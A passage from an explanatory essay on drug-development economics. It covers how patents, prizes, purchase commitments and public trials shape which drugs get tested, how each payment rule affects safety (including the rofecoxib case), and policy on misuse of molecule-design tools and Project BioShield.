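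Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, argue that companies avoid trials like the second one because the patent term keeps running during a trial and because managers may care too little about distant profits. Some preference for short trials is reasonable, since society also prefers to have a drug sooner, but Budish and his colleagues argue that companies prefer them too strongly.

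Their model compares the time a drug spends under patent with its whole useful life. If a benefit is worth a fraction δ of what it would be worth a year earlier, and a company files a patent lasting *T* years when trials of *t* years begin, the patent covers this share of the drug's value:

1 − δ^(*T* − *t*).

With a 20-year patent and δ at 0.95, the share is 54% for a drug that needs five years of trials, 23% for one that needs 15 years, and zero for one that needs 20. The Hatch-Waxman extension reduces this gap but does not eliminate it. If protection started at approval and lasted *k* years, the share would be 1 − δ^*k*, however long the trials took.

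To test the argument, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived.

| Type of patient | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Poor prospects | over 17,000 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | about 50% | about 10,000 |
| Cancer is still in one place | about 70% | about 6,000 |
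| No cancer yet; trial aims to prevent it | not applicable | about 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken this association.

Leukaemias and lymphomas offered a way to check whether companies neglected early cancers because the trials took too long, or because early cancers were harder to study or patients wanted drugs for them less. For these blood cancers, regulators often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, such as blood cell counts. A trial can then finish quickly even when patients live for years. Companies did not neglect the slower blood cancers, which is what we would expect if long trials were the problem. For a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers.

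A second check compared publicly and privately funded trials. When survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Nearly every trial longer than 20 years had public funding. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer either relied on surrogate endpoints or came from publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues estimated how much life patients might have lost because of the missing research. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for the slower blood cancers than for other cancers with similar starting survival. If the others had improved as much, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That is 1.07 years of life lost per patient, or about 890,000 years for Americans diagnosed in 2003. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion,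 with a plausible range of $7 billion to $172 billion.

That total measures what faster trials might have achieved, not the harm done by patents. Faster trials would help patients under any payment system. Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, lists as a limitation that the estimates are not direct evidence about patents. The data also cannot separate the effect of fixed patent terms from that of impatient managers.

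The statistician Chris Barker argues in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* that the registry is a poor guide to what companies do, because it holds mostly trials that the National Cancer Institute sponsored. This is a fair reason to distrust the exact percentages, especially as about half the records did not list a funder. But only 2.3% of the trials in the industry-sponsored set that Barker prefers were for prevention, and Budish and colleagues found the same bias among approved drugs.

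*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* raises a different objection, which is that companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and bowel cancer, whose patients often survive for years. But these cancers are also very common, so they offer large markets. Comparing early and late stages of the same cancer is more relevant, and Budish and colleagues still found fewer trials for the early stages.

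The comparison with blood cancers doesn't account for possible scientific differences between slow and fast ones that are unrelated to trial length, and neither critic mentions this. Budish and colleagues found that the fastest-killing blood cancers attract no more trials than other deadly cancers. This is evidence against a scientific advantage shared by all blood cancers, but the slower ones could still have one.

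There is good evidence that long trials deter companies, but weaker evidence that patents are the main reason. Budish and colleagues estimate that cutting a year from the wait would raise research by 7% to 23%. Surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait only where they predict survival. Across cancer trials, measuring the time before a tumour grows instead of survival saves about 11 months on average, according to the limbic, a medical news service.

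Public trials could cover some of what companies avoid, but their enrolment has fallen relative to that of company trials. Companies enrolled 4.8 times as many adults in American cancer trials as federal sponsors did in 2008 to 2012, and 9.6 times as many in 2018 to 2022, according to HealthDay's *2008 to 2022 saw rise in industry sponsored adult cancer clinical trials* (2024).

### Pills, biologics and American prices

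American law also gives companies a reason to prefer biologics to pills. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate prices for some of the drugs it spends most on, if they have no generic or biosimilar competitor. A negotiated price can take effect about nine years after approval for a small-molecule drug and about 13 years for a biologic.

Suppose a pill earns $1 billion a year and negotiation would cut that by $300 million. If the lower price takes effect four years sooner, the maker loses about $400 million, valued at launch, or roughly 5% of what 14 protected years are worth. Based on the estimate by Dubois and colleagues, a 5% smaller reward would lead to about 1% fewer such pills. If the number of new drugs instead changes in proportion to sales, there would be about 5% fewer.

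The nine-year rule may discourage follow-up trials more. Companies usually test a cancer drug first in advanced disease and later in early disease. The nine years at full price run from the first approval, so if a trial in early disease takes six more years, the company has only three left. This adds to the existing bias against long trials.

There is still little evidence that investment has moved. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to prevent only about 1% of new drugs over 30 years. Researchers at the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, have reported fewer new trials of approved drugs since the law passed, and the fall was larger for pills. But interest rates rose and biotech funding shrank at the same time. Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib, a pill, four months after the law passed, so the rule did not deter every buyer.

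The first ten negotiated prices took effect this year, and another 15 take effect in January 2027. Congress widened the exemption for rare-disease drugs in 2025. The EPIC Act would give pills the same 13 years as biologics, but the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The Trump administration has also proposed most-favoured-nation pricing, which ties American prices to the lowest abroad. Under two Medicare schemes, GLOBE and GUARD, companies would pay rebates on drugs that cost more than the lowest list price among 19 other countries, adjusted for national income. CIDRAP's *Meant to cut US prescription drug prices* reports a *Lancet* study of 195 patented drugs that found the first phase could save Medicare about $11.6 billion.

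Most of that saving may never arrive, because the administration has made confidential deals with 26 companies, and exempting their drugs would remove nearly 80% of it. For three-quarters of the drugs, Medicare's saving would be almost four times the drug's yearly sales in the country that set the price. A company could therefore gain by raising its price there or by not selling the drug there. Because the deals are confidential, investors also find it hard to judge what a new drug will earn.

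### Does AI widen the search or narrow it?

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million research papers. They found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. It tended to concentrate on topics where data were already plentiful.

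A 5% narrowing is modest, and the study covers published science, not which drugs companies choose to develop. But drug data are also most plentiful for familiar targets, which many companies already pursue. Santoro (2026) likewise sees investors' money concentrating on molecule design, because AI does that part of the work well.

Small companies often license their drug candidates to larger ones. In *Licensing and Innovation Regimes in Pharmaceutical R&D*, Liberatore and Riccaboni (2026) find that this market works better for incremental drugs than for novel ones. Buyers can judge a variation on a known drug fairly well, but they have much less evidence when nobody has tested the mechanism. An AI start-up that needs a partner to pay for trials therefore has another reason to design a me-too drug, one that works much like a drug already on sale.

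But cheap discovery also lowers the sales a drug needs to break even. Suppose trials cost $1 billion for each approved drug and discovery costs another $500 million, including failures and investors' returns. With 14 years of protection, a company needs a profit of $204 million a year to cover these costs. If discovery were free, it would need $136 million. Drugs that would earn between those amounts would then be worth developing, which could help patients with moderately rare diseases.

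Drugs that would earn $20 million a year still fall far short of breaking even, while those that would earn $500 million attract even more competitors. Cheap discovery therefore offsets the market's bias toward high-earning drugs near the break-even point, but probably strengthens it among the top earners. The trials themselves may also limit drug development. *Counting Clinical Trials* (2024) found that the number of published trials stayed stable over roughly a decade while other research meant to turn science into treatments grew.

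### Four candidates compared

The four candidates below are hypothetical. Trial costs include the cost of failures and the return owed to investors up to launch. Health gains are relative to the best existing treatment.

| Candidate | Trial cost per success | Yearly profit from sales | QALYs gained a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Me-too cancer pill | $1 billion | $250 million | 2,000 |
| Off-patent drug to prevent dementia | $4.5 billion | $5 million | 200,000 |
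| Last-resort antibiotic | $1 billion | $20 million | 10,000 |
| Tuberculosis vaccine | $1 billion | $30 million | 1 million |

With 14 years under patent and a 10% return, the cancer pill's profits are worth $1.84 billion at launch, so a company develops it. The antibiotic's are worth $147 million and the vaccine's $221 million, so companies develop neither. The dementia drug has no patent, and copies are already on sale. Real research fits this pattern. Cancer drugs accounted for about half of all randomised drug trials in 2017, according to *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, while Achaogen went bankrupt despite having an approved antibiotic. Companies run many Alzheimer's trials, and IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026) reports that the number is growing, so the dementia drug's problem is its lack of protection from copies, not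 a lack of patients.

If the cancer pill could not be patented, a long enough period of exclusivity from approval would make its trials worth paying for. Five years would be worth $948 million, just short of the trial cost, and nine years would be worth $1.44 billion. The antibiotic and the vaccine would still earn too little.

Twelve years of exclusivity could pay for the dementia drug's trials only if regulators removed the cheap copies, as they did with colchicine, because doctors would otherwise prescribe those. If five million people took the drug, a profit of about $130 each a year would cover the trials. The evidence on existing exclusivity periods supports these judgements fairly well, though nobody has tried a 12-year period for a new use of an old drug.

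A prize based on health gains almost reverses the order. The table shows how much a fund would have to pay per QALY, over ten years, for each candidate to break even without other income.

| Candidate | Payment needed per QALY |
|---|---|
| Tuberculosis vaccine | $163 |
| Dementia drug | about $3,700 |
| Antibiotic | about $16,300 |
| Cancer pill | about $81,400 |

At $300 per QALY, the rate in the earlier Health Impact Fund example, only the vaccine would go ahead. At $5,000, the dementia drug would too, but the fund would pay the vaccine's maker about 30 times what it needed, so rich and poor countries would probably need separate funds. Whether the antibiotic would go ahead depends on how officials value protection against future resistance. This is all untested, because no prize has yet paid for a full drug development programme.

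An advance purchase commitment suits the vaccine best. Donors would have to add about $780 million at launch to make up for its low sales, and more if the company had to build a factory. The pneumococcal scheme is decent evidence that such commitments expand supply, but it did not speed up research. The claim that a commitment would get an early vaccine through its trials therefore rests on theory. An American review voucher, which a tuberculosis vaccine could earn, would bring in perhaps $150 million.

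A subscription for the antibiotic would have to total about $163 million a year worldwide, roughly six times England's highest fee. No subscription has yet led a company to develop a new antibiotic. A promise to buy doses would give a company little reason to pay for the dementia drug's trial, since other companies could fill the orders with copies without having paid for it. The cancer pill needs no such promise, because insurers already pay for drugs like it.

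Public trials are the natural way to test the dementia drug. Suppose a trial costs $300 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and that the drug, if it works, adds two million QALYs over ten years. The government would then pay $1,500 per expected QALY, not counting the cost of the pills. Public funders have run trials like this before, including one that led the FDA to approve tamoxifen, an existing cancer drug, for preventing breast cancer in women at high risk.

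Good evidence also supports public trials of the vaccine. Charities are already paying for a late-stage tuberculosis trial, and DNDi has taken a sleeping sickness drug to approval. The antibiotic could also get through publicly funded trials, but it would still need a subscription afterwards. A public fund would probably turn down the cancer pill, which adds little health for its cost on these figures, but officials could not know before phase 3 that the gain would be so small.

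## How each payment rule affects safety

How carefully a company looks for harm depends partly on when it gets paid. A company paid through sales loses income if it discovers a serious side effect after launch, while a company rewarded for approval already has its money. Safety also concerns people who never take the drug, because someone could misuse the software that designs it.

### When the money arrives

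| Payment rule | What triggers payment | What a late harm costs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Patent or exclusivity | Sales after approval | Future sales, if doctors learn of the harm |
| Voucher or prize for approval | Approval | Nothing, unless the funder can reclaim the money |
| Prize for health gain | Measured benefit each year | Part of the payment, if the fund measures harm |
| Advance purchase commitment | Doses delivered | Payment for doses not yet delivered |
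| Subscription | Keeping the drug available | The fee, if the buyer cuts or ends it |
| Public trial contract | Running the trial | Nothing directly |

Suppose the hypothetical pill that earns $250 million a year has eight protected years left. For $50 million, its maker could run a study with a 10% chance of finding a harm that would end sales. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would value those sales at about $1.3 billion today, so the study's expected cost is roughly $180 million, including the 10% chance of losing the sales. If nobody else is likely to find the harm, the company's only gains from running the study are a clear conscience and fewer lawsuits.

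A payment for health gain, as in the Health Impact Fund, also falls when a drug causes smaller harms. If a side effect cut a drug's yearly benefit from 1 million QALYs to 800,000, its payment in the earlier example would fall from $300 million to about $242 million. But the company would still prefer that nobody found the side effect, so this kind of prize protects patients only if someone independent of the company measures the harm.

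### Selling before the proof

Accelerated approval shows how companies behave when sales begin before the evidence is complete. Since 1992, the FDA has let some drugs for serious diseases onto the market based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do benefit. Until the results are in, the company is paid the same price whether or not the drug works.

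Many of these trials run late. According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, 104 of the 278 applications approved this way still had incomplete trials by May 2022, and 35 of those had missed a planned completion date. Public insurers had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

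Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients got a drug earlier as a result. Those patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or $263,000 per year of life gained. Three of the 90 uses produced 68% of the gain. More than half the patients took a drug for a use with no proven effect on survival.

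These are modelled figures, and a drug can help patients without extending their lives. But the FDA's follow-up was lenient by the same measure. It converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, though only 25 of those had evidence of longer survival. The American Association for Cancer Research reports a similar gap in an earlier group of 46 approvals, of which 43% showed a clinical benefit after more than five years but 63% were converted.

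Drugs that don't work also seem to wait longer for a final decision. For breast cancer, the FDA or the company settled a drug's status after an average of 16 months if it extended survival and 36 months if it did not. Companies expecting bad news may take their time, or large benefits may show up quickly, and the data can't separate these explanations. Either way, delay is expensive. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the usual length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell by about a third.

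Follow-up trials can show that a drug is harmful as well as that it doesn't work. The FDA gave Tazverik, a cancer drug, accelerated approval in 2020, knowing that 1.7% of patients had developed a new cancer. This year the FDA reported results from a later trial that combined Tazverik with two other drugs. In that trial, 18 of 318 patients developed new blood cancers, compared with none in the control group, and three of the 18 died. The maker, Ipsen, is withdrawing the drug.

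In 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is*. This should help, since *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials that started before approval finished sooner. Among cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, the average time to withdrawal for those without a benefit had already fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

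Payment could add to the pressure on companies to finish their confirmatory trials. An insurer might pay 60% of the price at first and put the other 40% in a separate account, which the company would receive when the trial confirmed a benefit. A company with an effective drug would then hurry to finish the trial, but one with an ineffective drug would still earn 60% for as long as it could delay. The insurer would therefore also have to reduce the first payment once the trial was late.

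### Rofecoxib

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. The drug had regular approval, so Merck had no confirmatory trial to finish.

In 2000, a large trial found more heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. One explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the randomised trials and found that, by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those on other treatments. Naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the difference.

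Independent researchers also pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx, with 20,152 participants, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been*. By June 2001, the pooled results showed about 35% more deaths and clotting events on the drug. No single trial was large enough to establish whether Vioxx raised these risks, and nobody published cumulative results as the trials were completed.

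Merck's own trial finally ended sales of rofecoxib. It tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel, which would have given the company a new use to sell, and it followed patients for long enough to reveal the harm. Merck therefore paid for the decisive evidence in the hope of further sales, but it found the harm by accident, more than three years after the pooled data could have given warning of it.

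The trial recorded 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Multiplying that rate by 80 million rofecoxib users gives 1.3 million people harmed, the figure in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). That figure is probably much too high, because many people took the drug for only weeks, and the same study found a higher risk only after three months of continuous use.

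### Racing to be first

Besides late harms, haste before approval is also a danger. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied haste among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a shared database that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so the quality of their work is unusually easy to measure.

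Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein's structure would receive, based on what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. They then compared projects with the highest predicted citations to those with the lowest. The projects with the highest predictions were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

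Work on promising proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as a project's promise rose, which points to competition as a cause. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment on 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who imagined none, and they planned slightly fewer checks.

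Later teams repaired most of the damage, but usually by repeating the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Repeating a rushed drug trial also means asking more patients to take the risk.

The finding applies only partly to drug trials. By Hill and Stein's reasoning, a race lowers quality when everyone agrees on which projects are promising, the runner-up loses a lot, and less time means worse work. Many drug companies do pursue the same targets. But a regulator reviews their trial plans and can reject the results, which no one does for a protein structure. Coming second can also pay very well, as zasocitinib may show. Haste is therefore more likely to harm the steps that regulators control least, such as choosing the candidate and the dose. It can still cause mistakes in late trials. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some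 volunteers half doses in its Covid-19 vaccine trial, an error that Hill and Stein think probably came from extreme time pressure.

A prize that goes only to the first company to win approval would encourage companies to rush, because the second would get no prize. Testing exclusivity would also encourage rushing, because it rewards whoever starts human trials first. Rai similarly argues that early patents favour speculators over careful researchers. A prize fund could reduce the rush by paying every company that wins approval within, say, two years of the first, although more companies would then run overlapping trials.

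### Hidden results

Rofecoxib's risk was visible only to someone who could combine the results of its trials. Secrecy also hides failed trials, which matters more as companies test more near-copies. If 28 companies each tested a different molecule against the same useless target, and each had the usual 2.5% chance of passing by luck, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one passed. A doctor who saw only that trial would think the drug worked. The FDA would know about failures in trials it had authorised, but doctors, insurers and rival companies would not.

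If failed trials went unpublished, companies would also pay to repeat each other's failures. An average phase 2 programme costs $59 million per candidate, so three companies that unknowingly test the same bad idea waste $118 million and expose two extra groups of patients to a drug that cannot help them. Publishing failures would also improve the software that chooses candidates, because it can hardly learn what fails in people from data made up mostly of successes.

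American law already requires many sponsors to post summary results within a year of finishing a trial. Phase 1 drug trials are exempt, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains, even though many drugs are first found to be toxic in these trials. In March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. The agency had found no results for 29.6% of the trials it checked, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

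The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but it has fined nobody in the past five years, according to RAPS. Even the maximum fine, $3.65 million a year, is small compared with the earnings a company could protect by hiding a result that threatens a $250 million drug. The EU also requires a summary within a year of a trial's end, whatever the outcome. Once the EU approves a drug, the company must also submit the full trial report for publication.

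Making payment conditional on publishing trial results could do more than fines, but the condition works better on money that companies receive before the result is known. Syed would make companies open their data when exclusivity ends, which reaches only drugs that succeeded. A prize fund has the same limitation, since a company whose drug failed expects no prize and loses nothing by withholding the results. If a government held back a tenth of a 25% tax credit on a $255 million phase 3 programme until the results were public, the company would have $6.4 million at stake whether the drug worked or not. Companies that claim no credit could pay a refundable deposit when they register the trial.

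### Who should pay for monitoring

In their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Epstein and Niazi want monitoring to continue after approval even where AI has strengthened the evidence. Most monitoring still depends on doctors and patients reporting suspected side effects. This works for rare and strange reactions but poorly for heart attacks, which are so common that a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller caused one.

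Health records can be better at revealing a drug's harms. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British family doctors' records to see how soon they could have detected rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. They compared the three months before a patient's heart attack, stroke or heart failure with earlier periods in the same patient's life. Patients were more likely to have been taking rofecoxib just before the event, and this pattern was clear within two years of the drug's launch. A second method, which compared these patients with similar people who had not had such an event, took three years to detect the risk and showed a much smaller increase, of 18% over the whole period.

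The researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A programme that checked 1,000 pairings of drugs and harms at the usual statistical standard would raise about 25 false alarms even if every drug were safe. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, so monitoring needs permanent staff as well as data. A false alarm can also frighten patients off a good medicine.

Companies should help pay for safety monitoring but should not control it. A levy of 0.1% on American spending on brand-name drugs would raise about $400 million a year, which an independent body could spend wherever the warning signs were strongest. The FDA already searches insurance claims and health records through a system called Sentinel, and it can order a company to study a suspected harm. Public funding of trials makes a separate budget for monitoring more important. If ten companies sell the same cheap pill, none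 of them will pay for a safety study, because customers would learn as much about its rivals' pills as about its own.

### Lawsuits and compensation

The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to look for harm even when sales do not. Suppose a drug earns its maker $250 million a year, but a hidden side effect costs patients $400 million a year. A company that thinks only about money will keep selling unless it expects to pay for more than 62.5% of the harm. Few companies would expect that when the harm is a common illness, because a patient can rarely prove that the drug caused it.

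Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American injury claims over rofecoxib (Vioxx), according to Parloff (2007), *Merck’s $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement*. It later paid another $950 million over how it had promoted the drug, including allegations that it misled people about heart risks, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. Rofecoxib brought in $2.5 billion a year, so Merck earned roughly $8 billion in revenue from it between June 2001 and the withdrawal, and paid $5.8 billion in the two cases.

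That doesn't show Merck kept selling the drug for this reason. Its costs came out of the $8 billion, and its shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day of the withdrawal. But a legal scholar told the Los Angeles Times (*Merck’s Vioxx tactic pays off*) that the settlement was a good one for the company, which had won 12 of the 17 cases that reached trial. The settlement could cover at most 26,500 claims. Even if the drug harmed only a tenth of the 1.3 million people in the highest estimate, most of those harmed got nothing from the settlement.

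Lawsuits can also discourage research, because a study that finds harm gives patients evidence to use in court. They also work badly for generic drugs. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that patients generally cannot sue a generic maker for failing to warn them, because the maker must use the same label as the original drug. If the government paid for a drug's trials and only generic companies sold it, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

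Congress created an alternative for vaccines after lawsuits had driven several makers out of the American market by the mid-1980s. A fund compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it, usually 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The tax doesn't depend on how many injuries a vaccine causes, so the fund helps patients but does little to make companies more careful. A similar fund for publicly tested drugs could charge more for drugs that cause more injuries, and its claims could serve as another warning of safety problems.

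### Misuse of design tools

Software that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but someone else could use the same predictions to look for poisons. Tools that design proteins or viruses for medicine carry a similar risk. Most drug projects pose little danger of this kind, and a harmful design can't hurt anyone until a skilled person makes it. But cheap discovery will give many more people access to capable tools.

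None of the payment rules takes this danger into account. A patent or a prize is worth the same to a company that controls who can use its software as to one that lets anybody download it. The victims of an attack would not be the company's customers, and no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic. Rewards for speed give companies a reason to skip checks on users, while rewards for open research, such as those in the Sanders bills, could pay people to release tools that need controls. Trial results, however, show doctors whether a drug helped patients and are of little use to an attacker, so governments can require companies to publish them without also requiring them to publish every model.

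Funders can attach conditions to their money. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A condition like this costs little and applies before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't bind a company that takes no federal money. Governments could reach more companies by setting the same condition for anyone who claims a research tax credit, a prize or an extended patent.

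In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a more direct rule that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders regardless of who was paying. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Many specialised biological tools fall outside that duty because they are not general-purpose and need far less computing power to train. Developers of the few dangerous ones could offer access through a monitored service instead of releasing the models themselves.

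### Project BioShield

Governments can also buy protection in case prevention fails. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which promised to buy vaccines and drugs against threats such as anthrax and smallpox. These products have almost no other customers, so the programme worked much like an advance purchase commitment.

Under Project BioShield's first large contract, VaxGen, a small Californian company, was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, with nearly all the money due on delivery. The company ran into technical problems, missed a deadline to start a trial, and lost the contract in December 2006. Taxpayers avoided paying for the undelivered doses but were left without a new vaccine. The Government Accountability Office concluded that officials had awarded the contract too early in the product's development.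 Congress responded by creating an agency to fund development and by allowing milestone payments before delivery.

The programme did better after that, buying an antibody against anthrax, a smallpox antiviral and a safer smallpox vaccine, all of which the FDA has approved. Researchers could not ethically test the antiviral against smallpox in people, so the FDA judged its benefit from animal studies and its safety from tests in healthy volunteers. In later trials against mpox, a related disease, the drug did not heal patients' sores faster than a placebo. It may still work against smallpox, but the government has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it without being able to find out whether it does.

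The vaccine proved useful in the 2022 mpox outbreak, which screening DNA orders could not have prevented. But a stockpile covers only the threats that officials anticipated years earlier, which might not include a newly designed one. It also needs steady funding. The United States once held about 20 million doses of the vaccine, but nearly all had expired by the time the outbreak began.
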